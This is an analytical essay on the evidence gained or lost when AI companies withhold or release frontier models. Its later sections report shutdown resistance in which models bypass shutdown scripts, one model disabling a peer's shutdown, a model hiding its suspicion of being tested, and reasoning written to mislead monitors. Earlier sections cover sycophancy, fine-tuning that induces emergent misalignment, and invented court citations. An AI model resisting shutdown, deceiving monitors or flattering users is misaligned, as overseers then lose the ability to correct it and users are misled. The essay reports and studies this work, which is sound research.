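The most serious objection to learning from misuse is that the misuse harms people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Criminals described in the September 2026 report took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment-card records, and reached airline systems that held data on tens of millions of passengers. The hacktivist stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. A company that withholds a model from the public avoids this harm but also loses the evidence.

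Only the harm that attackers could not have done without the model counts against its release. Anthropic calls this uplift and judges it by the speed, scale and depth of an attack. But it can't observe what attackers would have managed without Claude, only what they asked Claude to do. Some would have switched models, as the virology platform did after refusals, and the campaign against Japan's prime minister apparently went ahead without ChatGPT. Others would have achieved less. Anthropic judged that the bird-flu researcher got mostly clerical help because the classifiers confined that person to weak models. This suggests that restricting access to strong capabilities reduces harm, even when people find a substitute.

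Defenders of release reply that misuse of weaker public models gives warning of what stronger ones will make possible. The extortion scheme came shortly before GTG-1002, and by 2026 the methods of GTG-1002 had spread. This is a good reason to keep releasing some models, but not necessarily the strongest ones. If a weaker model gives enough warning, a company can release it and withhold the stronger one. The company would then miss only misuse that requires the stronger model's abilities, such as attacks that run for days without human help. How much that matters depends on how far the public model lags behind the withheld one.

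A second reply is that similar capabilities soon appear in open-weight models, whose developers cannot ban anyone. Mali's surveillance system, the Chinese campaign and the malware Google described all used models running outside the control of the companies that reported these cases. On this view, withholding a model only delays the harm and leaves companies with no experience of handling it. But the delay is valuable if people use the time to fix software, and the misuse reports do not measure how long open-weight models take to catch up. A company's experience with its own logs also would not help it detect attacks that use someone else's model.

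Misuse attempts can also produce a lot of evidence while doing little harm. The chikungunya investigation began with a request that a classifier had refused, and OpenAI learned of the plan against Japan's prime minister from a request its model rejected. A company with strong safeguards on a public model can still see who is trying to misuse it and why, but it learns less about what those people could do if they succeeded. If the safeguards drive misusers to weaker models, as Anthropic's record on Fable suggests, releasing the strongest model causes less harm but also produces less evidence of misuse.

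Withholding a model from the public does not stop people from trying to get access to it. One Russian-speaking criminal stole keys from a firm that tested models, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. His stated aim was to obtain an unreleased version of Claude, but he failed. The attempt appeared in Anthropic's logs because he carried it out using Claude, which he accessed with stolen keys.

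## Effects on users and institutions after wide use

Misuse reports cover people who set out to do harm. A public model also affects people who use it as its maker intended, such as a lonely person who chats with it every evening or a litigant who asks it for precedents. These effects can occur without anyone breaking a rule, so classifiers built to detect forbidden requests mostly miss them.

### Why tests before release miss these effects

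Some effects build up over months. A tester can ask a model a thousand questions in an hour, but an hour of testing cannot show whether someone who talks to it daily for six months will see their friends less. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 fifteen weeks after it began using Mythos Preview internally, so a six-month study that started when internal use began would have finished after the release.

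Other effects fall on people who are rare in any test group. OpenAI estimates that about 7 in 10,000 weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 1,000 ordinary volunteers would include fewer than one such person on average. A company could recruit people with these conditions, but it would expose them to a model with unknown effects on them. It would also see only how they respond under supervision, while the concern is about people who use the model alone.

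Effects on institutions are even harder to test because institutions respond to one another. For example, lawyers file briefs citing cases that a model invented, judges start requiring proof that someone checked the citations, and software firms sell checking tools to both. A developer can measure how often a model invents a case, but it cannot build a test that includes judges, law firms and people too poor to hire a lawyer, all adjusting to each other's behavior.

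### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model it had offered in ChatGPT since the previous May. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the update passed the company's checks:

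- Tests on fixed sets of prompts, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it.
- Staff who try out each model by hand did not name sycophancy as a problem, but some said that the model "felt" slightly off.
- No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

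OpenAI had to choose between the numbers and its testers' unease. It went with the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

The company's explanation also shows why the A/B test failed. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Flattered people tend to give good ratings, so a test of whether users liked the model could miss sycophancy for the same reason the training had encouraged it. A larger A/B test of the same kind would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the update. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

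Public use exposed the problem within days. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's first statement, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

This is good evidence that release can reveal what tests miss, but weaker evidence that only release could have done so, because some testers had sensed the fault beforehand and OpenAI could have acted on their judgement. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, allowing personality problems to block a launch, and planning an optional "alpha" phase, a form of limited external deployment, for users who want to give direct feedback. It also said that it had come to recognise how many people asked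 ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Of these lessons, this one most clearly depended on public use.

The problem persisted in the industry after it became known. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises a *Nature* report on an analysis of 50 known quirks of language models. The researchers gave 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 the prompts that had once revealed each quirk. Nearly half of the quirks had mostly disappeared, on average about 16 months after someone first described them. But the newer models approved of users' preferences more often than the older ones. The analysis appeared in a blog post without peer review and tested replies to fixed prompts, not effects on people.

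### Signs of crisis and reliance among ChatGPT users

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said in the system card that it was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported that GPT-5 reduced poor responses in mental-health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. OpenAI also admitted there that its systems had sometimes failed in sensitive situations, and listed safeguards in long conversations among the things to strengthen.

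OpenAI then worked with more than 170 clinicians to define good and bad responses, estimated how often people in distress used ChatGPT, and updated GPT-5 on 3 October. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the estimates and the old and new versions' scores on deliberately difficult tests.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Good responses, previous GPT-5 | Good responses, updated GPT-5 |
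|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. With 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, as in April, 0.15% would be 750,000 people and 0.07% would be 350,000. Some people would be in more than one group.

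These figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Some people in any large population have psychotic symptoms or think about suicide, and OpenAI published no comparison with similar people who don't use a chatbot. The estimates are also uncertain. OpenAI says that a detector for something so rare has to accept false alarms to catch many of the real cases, and that its figures may change materially as its methods improve. Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed on whether they were desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Outsiders cannot repeat the count because OpenAI holds the conversations.

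The clearest gain from public use was better tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that the company built its new evaluations around cases its existing models handled badly. The earlier tests were too easy, so a model could improve on its predecessor at launch and still score 27% two months later. Public use also showed OpenAI how much a model's reliability depends on the length of a conversation. The company built difficult long conversations from real scenarios and estimated that its latest models responded reliably in more than 95% of them. In later work on recognising risk from context, OpenAI still described detecting warning signs spread across many ordinary messages as a difficult, long-term problem.

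### A four-week trial of chatbot use and loneliness

Usage logs record what people type but not how their lives change. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that studied such changes, run at the MIT Media Lab with researchers from OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

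At the end of the study, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and compulsive use. These associations held after the researchers adjusted for each person's initial scores. For the same amount of time, people who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but the advantage faded with heavier use. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who had open-ended ones.

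Fang and colleagues randomised the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk. Talking longer may therefore have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have talked to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, and the researchers could not rule out a holiday or a change of season as the reason.

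The trial and OpenAI's usage estimates cover different people. Trial participants averaged 5.32 minutes of use a day and started with a mean dependence score of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, a group of 981 would include one or two people with heightened attachment. A trial this size can detect small shifts in the average person, but it includes too few vulnerable people to determine whether chatbots make them worse. The logs include the severe cases, but they can't be used to determine this either because they have no record of how those people would have fared without ChatGPT.

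A company could run the same trial on a withheld model. It needs fewer than a thousand volunteers and lasts four weeks, which fits within the usual period of internal testing. But the researchers had a reason to run it because people were already using public chatbots for companionship. They mention a 2.3-million-member Reddit community about AI companions.

### Invented citations in court

Before ChatGPT's release, developers could measure how often language models made things up, but not how many people would submit the fabrications in court. In June 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Opposing lawyers and judges have continued to find such citations, and the evidence is public because courts publish their decisions.

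Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of these decisions. It covers cases in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions written that year. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put it at 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

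The number of new cases per quarter may have peaked. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, and thinks that invented citations, though much discussed, are not a major problem. The decline is uncertain because he keeps finding older decisions. If the quarterly figures cover every case from 2026, his total for earlier years has grown from about 712 to 944 since last December. The third-quarter count may well grow in the same way. In Canada, where another group keeps its own count, Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports 8 decisions in 2024, 104 in 2025 and 146 from January to 24 September 2026, with no sign of a peak.

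Most people whose court filings contain AI hallucinations have no lawyer. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* cites a LawDistrict analysis in which self-represented litigants accounted for 60% of the American cases. In Canada the share is 83%. Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court, observed that their filings had become better written but contained more fictitious references, which courts now have to check one by one. A deployment limited to law firms would not have reached most of these litigants or revealed most of the burden on the courts.

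The errors have also spread from the parties to judges and arbitrators. In May 2026 Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in a case where Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI. The court also barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. In April a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. Accuracy tests would not have predicted that a false citation could pass through a prosecutor or an arbitrator into a ruling.

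### Coursework, journals and open-source projects

Schools have responded to AI in ways that conflict with what employers want. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that Berkeley Law now bars AI for most coursework. Yet in a 2026 survey, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. A developer can test before release whether a model writes a passing essay, but not whether teachers will ban it, redesign their assignments or ignore it.

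Scientific journals face a problem like the courts'. According to UA.News, newer models almost never invent academic references, but Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, warned that fabricated references in papers had increased since 2023. He thought the probable reason was wider use of language models, including older ones. A more accurate model does not help journals much while authors still use older ones. Peer reviewers can use the same models, so editors can't be sure whether a report reflects the reviewer's judgement or a chatbot's.

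Volunteers who maintain open-source software have complained of a similar burden from AI-written bug reports. Anyone can generate a plausible report in a minute, but a maintainer may need hours to confirm that the flaw does not exist. Each report may look harmless to the company whose model wrote it, since finding bugs is useful. The damage comes from the volume of reports, and maintainers see it long before the company does.

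### Young workers in exposed jobs

The effect on employment has the longest and most disputed record. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use monthly data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American workers. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could take over, as rated with GPT-4.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs. This gap was 15% in the data to July 2025. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew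 by about 6%.

Before release, a developer can estimate which occupations a model might affect, much as the GPT-4 ratings do. But those ratings apply to each occupation as a whole, so they could not show that outcomes would worsen for young workers but not for their older colleagues.

Remote work, rather than AI, may explain much of the gap, because managers who work from home find juniors harder to supervise and prefer experienced staff. In *The broken ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million hires and 407 million job postings in four countries. When they analyzed AI exposure and remote work separately, a large difference in either predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they estimated both together, the effect of remote work remained, but that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

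The two explanations are hard to separate because many of the same jobs are exposed to both remote work and AI. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a commentary on the paper, gives a correlation of 0.77 between the two exposures. It also notes that the junior share of hiring was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT was released, a drop that AI cannot explain. The management scholar Peter Cappelli, who has seen remote work hurt junior staff, told Fortune (2026) that the study's measures of remote work were very indirect. Lambert and Schindler partly answer this criticism, since they got similar results when they repeated the analysis with firms' actual adoption of remote work. Temple University (2026) describes a separate study by the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower earnings for new workers in jobs suited to remote work and no consistent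 harm in jobs exposed to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found persists after they control for remote work and exclude technology firms, and that it is widest where people use AI to automate tasks rather than help with them. But in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revised paper, they concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap. They say they are describing a pattern, not estimating what AI caused.

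European findings are also mixed. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that Germany's ifo Institute found a 14% fall in full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in highly exposed occupations since late 2022. Eurofound, an EU agency, studied jobs where people actually use AI across 27 countries and found that hiring had slowed by similar proportions for younger and older workers.

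Young people have lost ground in jobs exposed to AI in at least two large economies, but AI probably accounts for well below the full 19%. After nearly four years of public use, researchers have a warning and a research programme but have not settled the cause. Employment data are therefore a poor basis for any release decision a company must make within months.

### Which effects depend on the strongest models

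Much of this evidence would have appeared even if companies had withheld their best models. GPT-4o had been public for almost a year when the update went wrong, and OpenAI could make the same mistake with users' ratings on a model of any strength. People in distress confide in whichever chatbot they already use. A company that keeps a weaker model public can replay those conversations on the withheld model, but it would miss harms that come from greater ability. For instance, a model that remembers months of conversation and argues more persuasively might create deeper attachment.

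Invented citations are mostly a fault of weaker models. If Charlotin is right that better models explain the recent decline, a company that withholds a more accurate model harms litigants by leaving them with one that makes more mistakes, even though no evidence is lost. Stronger models may replace fake cases with errors that are harder to see. Hicks describes AI mistakes that range from invented cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client, and a court can detect an invented case much more easily than a poor argument.

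Bug reports could change in a similar way. Weak models burden maintainers with reports of flaws that do not exist, whereas a model as good at finding flaws as Claude Mythos could report more real ones than maintainers have time to fix. Data from the weaker model would misrepresent this problem, since filtering out false reports would not reduce a backlog of true ones. A company could learn about the backlog by giving the strong model to a few projects and measuring how quickly they fix the flaws it finds.

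Evidence from weaker models could mislead most about employment. Experienced workers show no comparable gap so far, perhaps because they rely on knowledge that nobody has written down. A model that can carry out a project over several weeks might replace some of that knowledge too, and payroll data from the years of weaker models would not show this in advance. Employers cannot buy such a model to replace workers while it stays internal, so withholding it delays both the harm and the evidence.

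If a company sells a model's work without selling access to the model, employers could buy finished legal research or software and hire fewer people to produce it. Economists would see the drop in hiring in payroll records, but they could not query the model to find out which tasks it had taken over.

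## Independent research and its need for access

Economists studying which tasks a model can take over need to query it, as do computer scientists investigating whether it deceives its users. While the model is on sale, they can choose their own questions, publish without the company's permission and repeat each other's experiments. They lose all of this when the company withholds the model. The size of the loss depends on how much researchers can learn with a paying customer's access.

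### Levels of research access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels. With black-box access, a researcher sends requests and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, or permission to fine-tune it (train it further on the researcher's own examples). White-box access adds the activations (the numbers a model computes as it works) and the gradients (which show how changes inside the model would alter its output). Charnock and colleagues wrote for outside evaluators who test a model before release, but independent researchers need much the same access.

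| Access | What a researcher can find out | Main risk to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Chat or API | How the model behaves with its safeguards on | Misuse, and rivals who train on the answers |
| Raw reasoning | Whether the model refused or was unable, and whether it planned to deceive | Rivals gain better training material |
| A version without refusal training or classifiers | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | Direct help with an attack |
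| Fine-tuning | Whether further training brings out harmful abilities or tendencies | Leaked methods for removing safeguards |
| Probabilities of each possible next word | How likely a rare answer is, without sampling it thousands of times | Clues to the model's size and design |
| Activations and gradients | Whether the model represents something that it does not write down | Reverse engineering |
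| Weights | All of the above, for as long as the researcher keeps the file | The company cannot withdraw the model |

A customer of a closed model usually gets little beyond the first row. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who can test only the commercial product may mistake a refusal for inability, and that request limits may keep the sample too small for firm conclusions. Querying alone has also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

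Going deeper requires help from whoever holds the model, as *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out for investigators of AI incidents. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes one way to provide this help, "de facto white-box" access, which lets an outsider run any analysis on the model without copying its parameters. This removes much of the risk of theft, but the company has to build and staff the system and decide who may use it.

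### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

The best-known discovery by outsiders on a commercial model required fine-tuning access, the fourth row of the table. Betley and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. The users in these examples had not asked for anything harmful. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. Science Media Centre Spain describes extreme responses, malicious recommendations and deception in up to half of the cases analysed.

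*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in their controls, where the training code was either secure or insecure but presented as educational. The flaws alone therefore do not explain the change, and their apparent purpose also mattered. The contrast may be less sharp, however, because *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that the same work found a much weaker effect from harmless data.

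This behaviour appeared only after further training, so nobody testing GPT-4o as OpenAI sold it would have seen it. But any customer of the fine-tuning service could have caused it by accident, so the finding concerned a real product. OpenAI's researchers reproduced and extended the finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of several other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice. Every set produced misalignment, and subtly wrong advice produced slightly more of it than obviously wrong advice.

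OpenAI then used white-box access to its own model to find a way to control the misalignment that outsiders had discovered with fine-tuning access. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers isolated an internal feature that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening the feature made the model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the behaviour.

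Outsiders would probably have found emergent misalignment on open-weight models, but later or with less confidence. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* notes that one of the two models with the most pronounced effect was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, whose weights are public. But *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* describes the effect as significantly less evident in smaller Qwen2.5 models than in GPT-4o, and the survey reports that misalignment grows with model size. Someone with only a small open model might have seen a few strange answers and dismissed them as noise.

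Once people knew what to look for, they could produce the effect on purpose in models whose internals they could inspect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026) uses three models, fine-tuned in medicine, finance and sport. Each model gave eight answers to each of 168 questions outside those fields, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the answers, respectively, were misaligned. The study also compared the likelihood each model assigned to a misaligned answer and to an aligned one, which an ordinary chat user cannot measure. In a validation set of ten such pairs, fine-tuning had shifted nine towards the misaligned answer in every model. The test slightly favours the medical model, because the answers came from it, but the other two shifted by about as much.

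### Shutdown resistance and its critics

Independent researchers sometimes need only ordinary API access. In September 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported that several leading models sometimes bypassed a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the set-up, in which a model worked through a series of questions and ran a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, it learned that the next use of the command would call a script that shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later questions.

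When the researchers added a prompt urging the model to comply with shutdown requests, the rate of resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results for the remaining twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions whether evidence that some current models resist in some situations supports the claim that future models will resist when the result would be an existential catastrophe.

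Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the same environment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company's interpretability team concluded from the model's reasoning that it was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main goal. When the team stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting. Palisade agrees that models resist to complete the task, not out of a drive to survive. The two groups may still differ on how reliably clearer instructions solve the problem, and Grok 4's result suggests that the same prompt does not work equally well on every model.

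Within months, in December 2025, a participant in a one-week project sprint run by BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, set out to rebuild Palisade's experiment from end to end. Palisade's claim, the rebuttal by a rival company and this independent attempt at replication all depended on models that anyone could query. If Palisade had been a contractor testing a withheld model, only the model's developer could have checked its result.

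Older or open models would have been poor substitutes here. A researcher who could test only the twelve models that mostly complied might reasonably have concluded that language models let people shut them down. Grok 4 and o3 responded so differently to one added prompt that testing one would not have reliably predicted how the other behaved.

A newer study raised the same dispute. Fortune (2026) reported in April that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz had found models protecting other models from shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a fellow model in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of positive interaction. A Google DeepMind team had found that this general kind of scheming dropped to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal, and that businesses almost never wrote prompts that did. Song, one of the newer study's researchers,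 replied that her team's prompts did not stress the goal's importance. Outsiders can check her reply by running the experiment, but they cannot check how businesses write their prompts, because the companies hold that evidence.

### Research that needs the company's cooperation

Questions about how people use a model belong to this second kind. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot that let outsiders study its usage data that spring, apparently the first of its kind at an AI company. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each used Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, to analyse roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers wrote the questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages.

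The Stanford team found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves. But in nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. METR's preliminary results indicate that newer models save coders considerably more time than older ones.

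Public data could have misled the researchers. They first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, where they could check the answers against the originals. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories on the Claude data. The researchers could not detect these errors themselves because they never saw the Claude conversations.

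The terms gave the researchers a good deal of independence. Anthropic could review the work only for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that would help people break its rules, and the researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company. A reviewer could interpret "confidential information" and "accuracy" broadly, but Anthropic also released the aggregate data, so others can judge the conclusions. In each study, Anthropic altered or removed categories that described how users had got around safeguards, which made up fewer than 5% of all categories, and told the researchers which ones. Anthropic calls the process slow and resource-intensive, and has not yet decided how far it can scale the programme.

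A company could run such a programme for a withheld model, but the conversations would come only from its employees and chosen partners. The programme could not produce a finding like Stanford's about what members of the public entrust to a chatbot.

Public release does not give outsiders access to a model's internals. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic, using interpretability tools, found that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. Even if Anthropic had put the model on general sale in April, only Anthropic could have observed this, because API customers cannot see the model's internals. Withholding a model therefore does not cause this kind of evidence to be lost.

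### Accounts, terms of use and safe harbour

Even on a public model, research into harmful behaviour can look like misuse, because a researcher measuring how often a model helps with forbidden requests has to send it forbidden requests. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes the company's main offer to outside safety researchers, usually $1,000 in API credits for work on topics the company considers high priority. Recipients get the standard models and no exemption from the usage policy, so Anthropic may act against an account whose prompts break the policy too often.

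Anthropic points researchers who need an exemption to two other routes. Someone who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to start an internal approval process, which favours people with connections. Someone who studies jailbreaks can apply to the bug bounty, which suits people looking for flaws more than people measuring ordinary behaviour. Anthropic receives thousands of applications for credits each month and may reject any of them without explanation.

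OpenAI's largest offer to academics is aimed at scientists and mathematicians who want to use AI in their work. It gives them free access to the company's most advanced models through 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). It does not include weights or training data, the main request of researchers who study AI itself. OpenAI also funds a safety fellowship whose members get API credits but no access to internal systems, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Funds New AI Safety Program & Talent Pipeline*.

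*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed two commitments that AI companies could make to reduce the risk for researchers. Under the legal commitment, a company promises not to sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. It also treats this research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, and waives any terms of use that forbid it. Under the technical commitment, the company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offers independent review of research proposals and a way to appeal suspensions, and does not restrict research on the grounds that it may hurt the company's interests.

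The legal promise is easy for a company to keep, but the technical one is harder because attackers also pose as security researchers, as the GTG-1002 spies did. Independent review of proposals addresses this problem, since reviewers can establish who applicants are before they send any suspicious prompts. Anthropic's programme lacks independent review, as the company decides on every application itself.

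### Retired models and closed fine-tuning

Experiments are hard to repeat once a company retires the model. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-5 and o3 for shutdown on 11 December 2026 and its remaining listed versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions will shut down with their base models. After the December shutdown, hardly anyone outside OpenAI will be able to check the 0% and 2% that Palisade measured. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a retired model, but replicating a paper that way would be expensive. Anthropic lets researchers request access to some retired models in special cases.

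Charnock and colleagues consider lasting access to the same model important for independent replication. Companies could provide it more easily than most other kinds of access. A retired model is usually weaker than the ones on sale, so outsiders who query it learn little that would help with misuse or copying. The main cost is the computing power needed to keep it available to a few dozen users.

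The loss of fine-tuning access may matter more. Since 7 May 2026 OpenAI has refused new jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model with it. On 2 July it also excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting jobs from its remaining self-serve customers. Anthropic offers fine-tuning only as a preview through Amazon's cloud service. If outside researchers had the idea behind emergent misalignment today, they could not test it through OpenAI's standard service unless they were already active fine-tuning customers.

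In early 2025, the public release of a leading model could give outsiders a fine-tuning service as well as a chatbot. A release now gives them mostly the model's answers. Each restriction of this kind reduces the evidence that a public model produces, so less evidence is lost, by comparison, when a model is withheld.

### What hidden reasoning costs researchers

Providers hide a model's raw reasoning partly to stop rivals from training on it, but this also deprives outside researchers of evidence, as the shutdown dispute shows. In Palisade's environment, a model that misread its instructions and one that wanted to avoid shutdown would produce the same commands. Google DeepMind could read the reasoning of its own model, Gemini, and see which explanation fitted better. Outsiders have to infer the answer by changing the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changes, which works but takes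 more trials and leaves the answer more open to dispute.

Charnock and colleagues list two further uses for a model's reasoning. It can show whether the model failed at a dangerous task because it was unable or because it declined to try, and it can contain signs of dangerous intentions that don't appear in the answer. The researchers who recovered encrypted reasoning in the summer of 2026 briefly had this kind of evidence about models from three companies, but only because of a flaw.

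Raw reasoning is an imperfect record. Mythos Preview had suspicions that it did not write down, and according to reports from inside Anthropic and OpenAI, the newest models write misleading reasoning for their monitors. Outsiders still need to see the reasoning, because finding out that it has become unreliable requires comparing it with what the model does, and they cannot do that while providers hide it.

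A company could show raw reasoning to approved researchers while hiding it from everyone else. Charnock and colleagues class this as black-box access, since it reveals nothing about the weights. A few hundred identified academics would also be a much smaller source of training material for rivals than millions of anonymous accounts, and a company could limit how much each academic collects.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

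One reply to these complaints is that safety researchers can work on open-weight models instead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimated in 2026 that these models trailed the frontier by about four months. With the weights, a researcher can fine-tune a model, read its reasoning, remove its refusals and inspect its activations. The researcher can't lose access through an account ban or the model's retirement, and closed companies don't risk having their models copied. If most findings carry over to closed frontier models, withholding one mostly delays independent research by a few months.

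Researchers can largely study mechanisms on open models. Work on emergent misalignment moved from a commercial model to open ones, where researchers traced it to a single direction in the model's activations, according to the survey. They found emergent misalignment even in base models, which have had no safety training. Methods for detecting deception from activations also have to be developed first on models whose activations their inventors can see, which today generally means open models.

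Open models are a weaker substitute for questions about how a particular model behaves. A company's training choices affect whether its model cheats, flatters users or ignores a shutdown request, and studying another developer's open model reveals little about those choices. Open models also lack the classifiers and account monitoring of a commercial product, so studying them cannot show whether those safeguards work or how many legitimate users they block.

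Four months is probably also too short an estimate of how far open models lag behind withheld ones. If Epoch compared open models with the best ones that outsiders could use, the full lag includes the time between internal use and public release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for fifteen weeks before a version of it reached the public. An open model four months behind the public frontier would have been more than seven months behind Mythos during that period. Research that requires abilities weaker models lack, such as working alone for days as an agent, would have had to wait that long.

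Whether the delay matters depends on how soon the results are needed. A team studying why fine-tuning on bad advice corrupts a model can wait until next year. But a government deciding this month whether a company may give its newest agent access to a hospital's network needs results on that agent, and cannot wait for an open model to catch up in the summer.

### Access to Mythos and other withheld models

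*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (Axios, 2026) describes the first outsiders to use Mythos Preview as handpicked. They got access to defend software, not to study the model. Some outside researchers did study it, and Anthropic's system card includes findings from Eleos AI Research, which studies the welfare of AI systems. Anthropic also promised to show the redacted passages of its Mythos risk report to some external reviewers, who could comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic chose both the researchers and the reviewers who could check its work.

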